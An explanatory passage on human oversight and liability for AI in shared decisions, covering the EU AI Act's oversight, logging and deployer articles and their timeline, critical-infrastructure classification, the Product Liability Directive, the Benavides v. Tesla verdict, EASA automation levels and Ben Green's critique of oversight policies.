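Someone other than the owner should also check the owner's work. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers the makers of large models, separates four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) adds that the people with these responsibilities need staff, money, information and computing power. A hospital could separate responsibilities on a small scale by making the head of radiology the owner and having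 a colleague who doesn't report to her check her work.

Incident reports, like logs of near misses, include only what somebody noticed. The man's bleed was discovered because he collapsed, but a bleed that healed by itself would not have been reported. Reports can therefore reveal a new kind of failure, but not how common it is.

An outside auditor can estimate how common it is with random checks like those described earlier. An auditor who reads just the hospital's documents learns only that it has a policy. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes a range of tests, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether oversight works. Even the best audit gives little information about what happened in one department on a particular night.

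Researchers have hardly studied whether any of these measures helps after an AI system has contributed to an error. *Agentic AI and related systems in nursing and nursing-adjacent work*, the review mentioned earlier, found no evaluation of accountability or redress after such an error in any of its 28 reports. Some of the systems gave nurses formal authority over the AI's work. In one, registered nurses reviewed and signed off all 1,606 automated phone calls that prepared patients for procedures. In another, a reception chatbot passed doubtful answers to a nurse, but its trigger missed six of the 40 answers that researchers later identified as uncertain or potentially harmful. Neither study examined what would happen if an error harmed a patient. The review covers only English-language journal reports connected with nursing, so evidence may exist in other fields.

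### What the EU AI Act will require

The European Union's AI Act puts most of its duties on systems it classes as high-risk. Its human oversight duties don't apply yet because an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), lawmakers attributed the postponement to late technical standards and delays in setting up national authorities.

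| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| Since 2 February 2025 | Bans on practices such as social scoring |
| Since 2 August 2025 | Duties for makers of general-purpose models |
| Since 2 August 2026 | Transparency duties, and enforcement powers for national authorities |
| From 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure |
| From 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices |

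Organisations that use AI must already support their staff in learning about it, as Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act: when does it become enforceable now?* (2026) notes. High-risk systems already on the market before the relevant date are exempt from the new duties unless their makers significantly change the design. A private hospital that installs a scan tool in July 2028 could therefore use it for years without these rules applying. Public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to make their older systems comply.

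Three articles of the Act matter most for shared decisions, and the European Commission publishes the text of each. *Article 14* covers design. A provider, the company that supplies the system, has to build it so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and spot anomalies
- stay aware of automation bias
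- interpret the output correctly
- ignore, override or reverse it
- stop the system in a safe state

When a system identifies people remotely, for example by their faces, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. EU or national law can waive this requirement for police and border control, where a false match may do the most damage.

The duty on automation bias is only to make it possible for people to be aware of the bias. This is a weak requirement, because awareness did not protect the clinicians in the chest X-ray experiment. An on-screen warning might satisfy that clause without changing what anyone does, although a regulator could still object that nobody was overseeing the system "effectively".

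*Article 12* requires high-risk systems to record events automatically, so that people can trace risks and monitor how the system works. It sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, where the log must include who verified each result. The head-scan tool's log could apparently comply without showing which radiologist read the scan or what was on her screen.

*Article 26* covers deployers, the organisations that use the system. They must give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, monitor the system, and report serious incidents immediately. If they have reason to think it may present a risk, as the Act defines the term, they must stop using it and alert the provider and the authorities. They must keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Six months would be too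 short for breast screening, where a missed cancer can take up to two years to appear.

Under these articles, someone investigating the man's missed bleed would probably have the AI's score and the name of a trained overseer. None of the three articles expressly requires a record of why the hospital raised its threshold. Article 26 also doesn't expressly require that the radiologist have enough time, and the closest it comes is requiring "support".

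Standards could fill in such details. A company that follows an official European standard can presume that it complies with the matching part of the Act. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026, reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. They have since published one such standard, on quality management, and the rest are still in development. A hospital preparing now has no official test of whether its oversight is effective.

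### Which control rooms the rules cover

AI in critical infrastructure counts as high-risk only if it meets three narrow conditions, according to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the Commission's draft guidelines. The system must be a safety component, meaning that it directly protects the infrastructure from physical harm. It must serve digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. A government must also have officially designated the operator as critical, so the same software can be high-risk at one company and not at another.

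The European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure* gives examples of AI systems that are and aren't high-risk, and the difference can be small. AI that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk. AI that warns a grid control room of a coming outage is not, because the operator decides what to do about it. A tool that forecasts grid imbalances is also not high-risk, even though, according to the page, a fault in it could affect the grid's stability. Two of the examples are hard to tell apart. A system that detects anomalies to support decisions about power distribution or shutdowns is high-risk, but one that detects anomalies for the operator to check is not.

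The agent that planned the six switching steps would probably be high-risk if it carried them out, since it would be directly protecting a line from overload. If it only recommended them, it might not be high-risk, although the operator would depend just as much on its forecast and repair times. The Act would then not require the advisory version to keep logs or support oversight. Yet Article 14 identifies automation bias as a particular concern for systems that give people information or recommendations. The guidelines are still a draft, and the Commission could fix this by considering how much operators depend on the advice.

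The scan tool would come under the rules by another route. The European Commission's *High-risk AI in regulated products* explains that AI can be high-risk because it is a regulated product or a safety component of one. The product must also require assessment by an outside body, as most diagnostic software does.

### Product liability and the Tesla verdict

The AI Act mainly regulates companies before harm occurs. The EU's new Product Liability Directive covers compensation afterwards. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and applies to products placed on the market from 9 December 2026. If a defect kills or injures someone, the manufacturer has to pay even if it took reasonable care.

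Two of its rules matter for shared decisions. If a manufacturer fails to obey a court order to disclose evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. And the manufacturer can't reduce what it owes the victim by pointing out that a third party, such as the radiologist, also made a mistake, though it can try to recover part of the money from that party under national law.

The directive might still not help the man with the bleed. If the manufacturer disclosed in the instructions that the tool misses one bleed in ten at a threshold of 0.30, and the hospital chose 0.30, a court may find that the tool was not defective. He would then have to sue the hospital under national negligence law. The Commission proposed a separate directive to make such claims easier when AI is involved, but withdrew it in 2025.

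American courts can divide fault between a driver and a manufacturer. In *Benavides v. Tesla*, a federal jury in Miami considered a 2019 crash in Florida. The driver was using Autopilot, Tesla's system for steering and controlling speed, when he bent down to find a dropped phone. The car ran through a junction and hit a parked vehicle, killing Naibel Benavides and badly injuring Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that the driver alone was to blame because he had overridden the system's speed control by pressing the accelerator. In August 2025 the jury held the driver 67% responsible and Tesla 33%. Tesla's share of the $129 million in compensation was about $43 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla said it would appeal.

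The jury assigned the larger share of responsibility to the driver, as people did in the experiment on drivers and automated cars, but it also held the company partly responsible. Under the European directive, if a court found the car defective, the victims could recover their full compensation from Tesla, and Tesla and the driver would settle his share between themselves.

Tesla had said it couldn't find some of the crash data, but an expert working for the victims recovered it from the car's computer. Tesla denied hiding it on purpose. Victims who can't afford such an expert have to rely on the data the company hands over, so the European presumption could matter a great deal to them.

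### Levels of teamwork in aviation

A regulator for one industry can be more specific than a law that covers uses from hiring to power grids. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) sorts AI systems by how they share work with people. The right-hand column applies its levels to the airliner's landing speeds.

| Level | EASA's description | A possible version in the cockpit |
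|---|---|---|
| 1A | Human augmentation | The AI displays the weight and the state of the runway |
| 1B | Help with decisions | The AI recommends speeds, and the pilots choose |
| 2A | Cooperation | The AI extends the flaps when a pilot directs it to |
| 2B | Collaboration | The AI and the pilots plan the approach together and swap tasks as conditions change |
| 3A | Advanced automation that people can override | The AI sets the speeds and flaps, and a pilot can step in |
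| 3B | Advanced automation that people can't override | The AI flies the approach after the pilots lose the ability to act |

In cooperation, the AI helps a pilot reach the pilot's own goal under a division of work fixed in advance. In collaboration, the pilot and the AI work towards a shared goal and maintain a shared understanding of the situation. After a mistake in cooperation, an investigator can compare the fixed division with the log. In collaboration, she would have to find out who held which task at the moment of the mistake, so the system would have to record every handover.

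The level describes the system's design, so it can't show how a crew used the system on a particular day. If two pilots always accept the recommended speeds, they are using a 1B system in a way that is closer to 3A, which nobody approved.

### Do oversight rules protect weak systems?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 such policies and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect of them. He also argued that the policies can do harm by helping to legitimise faulty algorithms. An agency can buy a tool it shouldn't be using, add an official who has no real control over it, and point to that official when somebody complains. Green would require agencies to show, before using an algorithm, that it suits the decision and that evidence supports the planned oversight. The public would then have a say in whether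 to approve it.

One reply is that oversight is meant to supplement other safeguards. Article 14 refers to risks that remain after a system has met the Act's other requirements, including accuracy and risk management, so a provider can't use an overseer to excuse a poor tool. Gaube and colleagues also describe oversight as one layer of control that can't deal with every risk, and they accept that it may not be humanly possible in some settings. Where it is possible, they think organisations can make it work by assigning, training and equipping people for it. Removing the overseer wouldn't improve a weak tool, and would leave nobody to catch its mistakes.

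The reply is right that badly designed oversight isn't a reason to give up on all oversight. But whether a given overseer can control a given system is a factual question, and Article 14 doesn't explicitly require anyone to test it. High-risk systems would have to meet much of Green's demand if regulators read "effectively" as requiring the kind of experiment at the demanding end of the compliance range, but his criticism will stand if they accept a checklist with a stop button and a training certificate. His criticism already applies to the grid tools that fall outside the high-risk category partly because an operator makes the final decision, since nobody has to show that the operator could tell when the tool was wrong.
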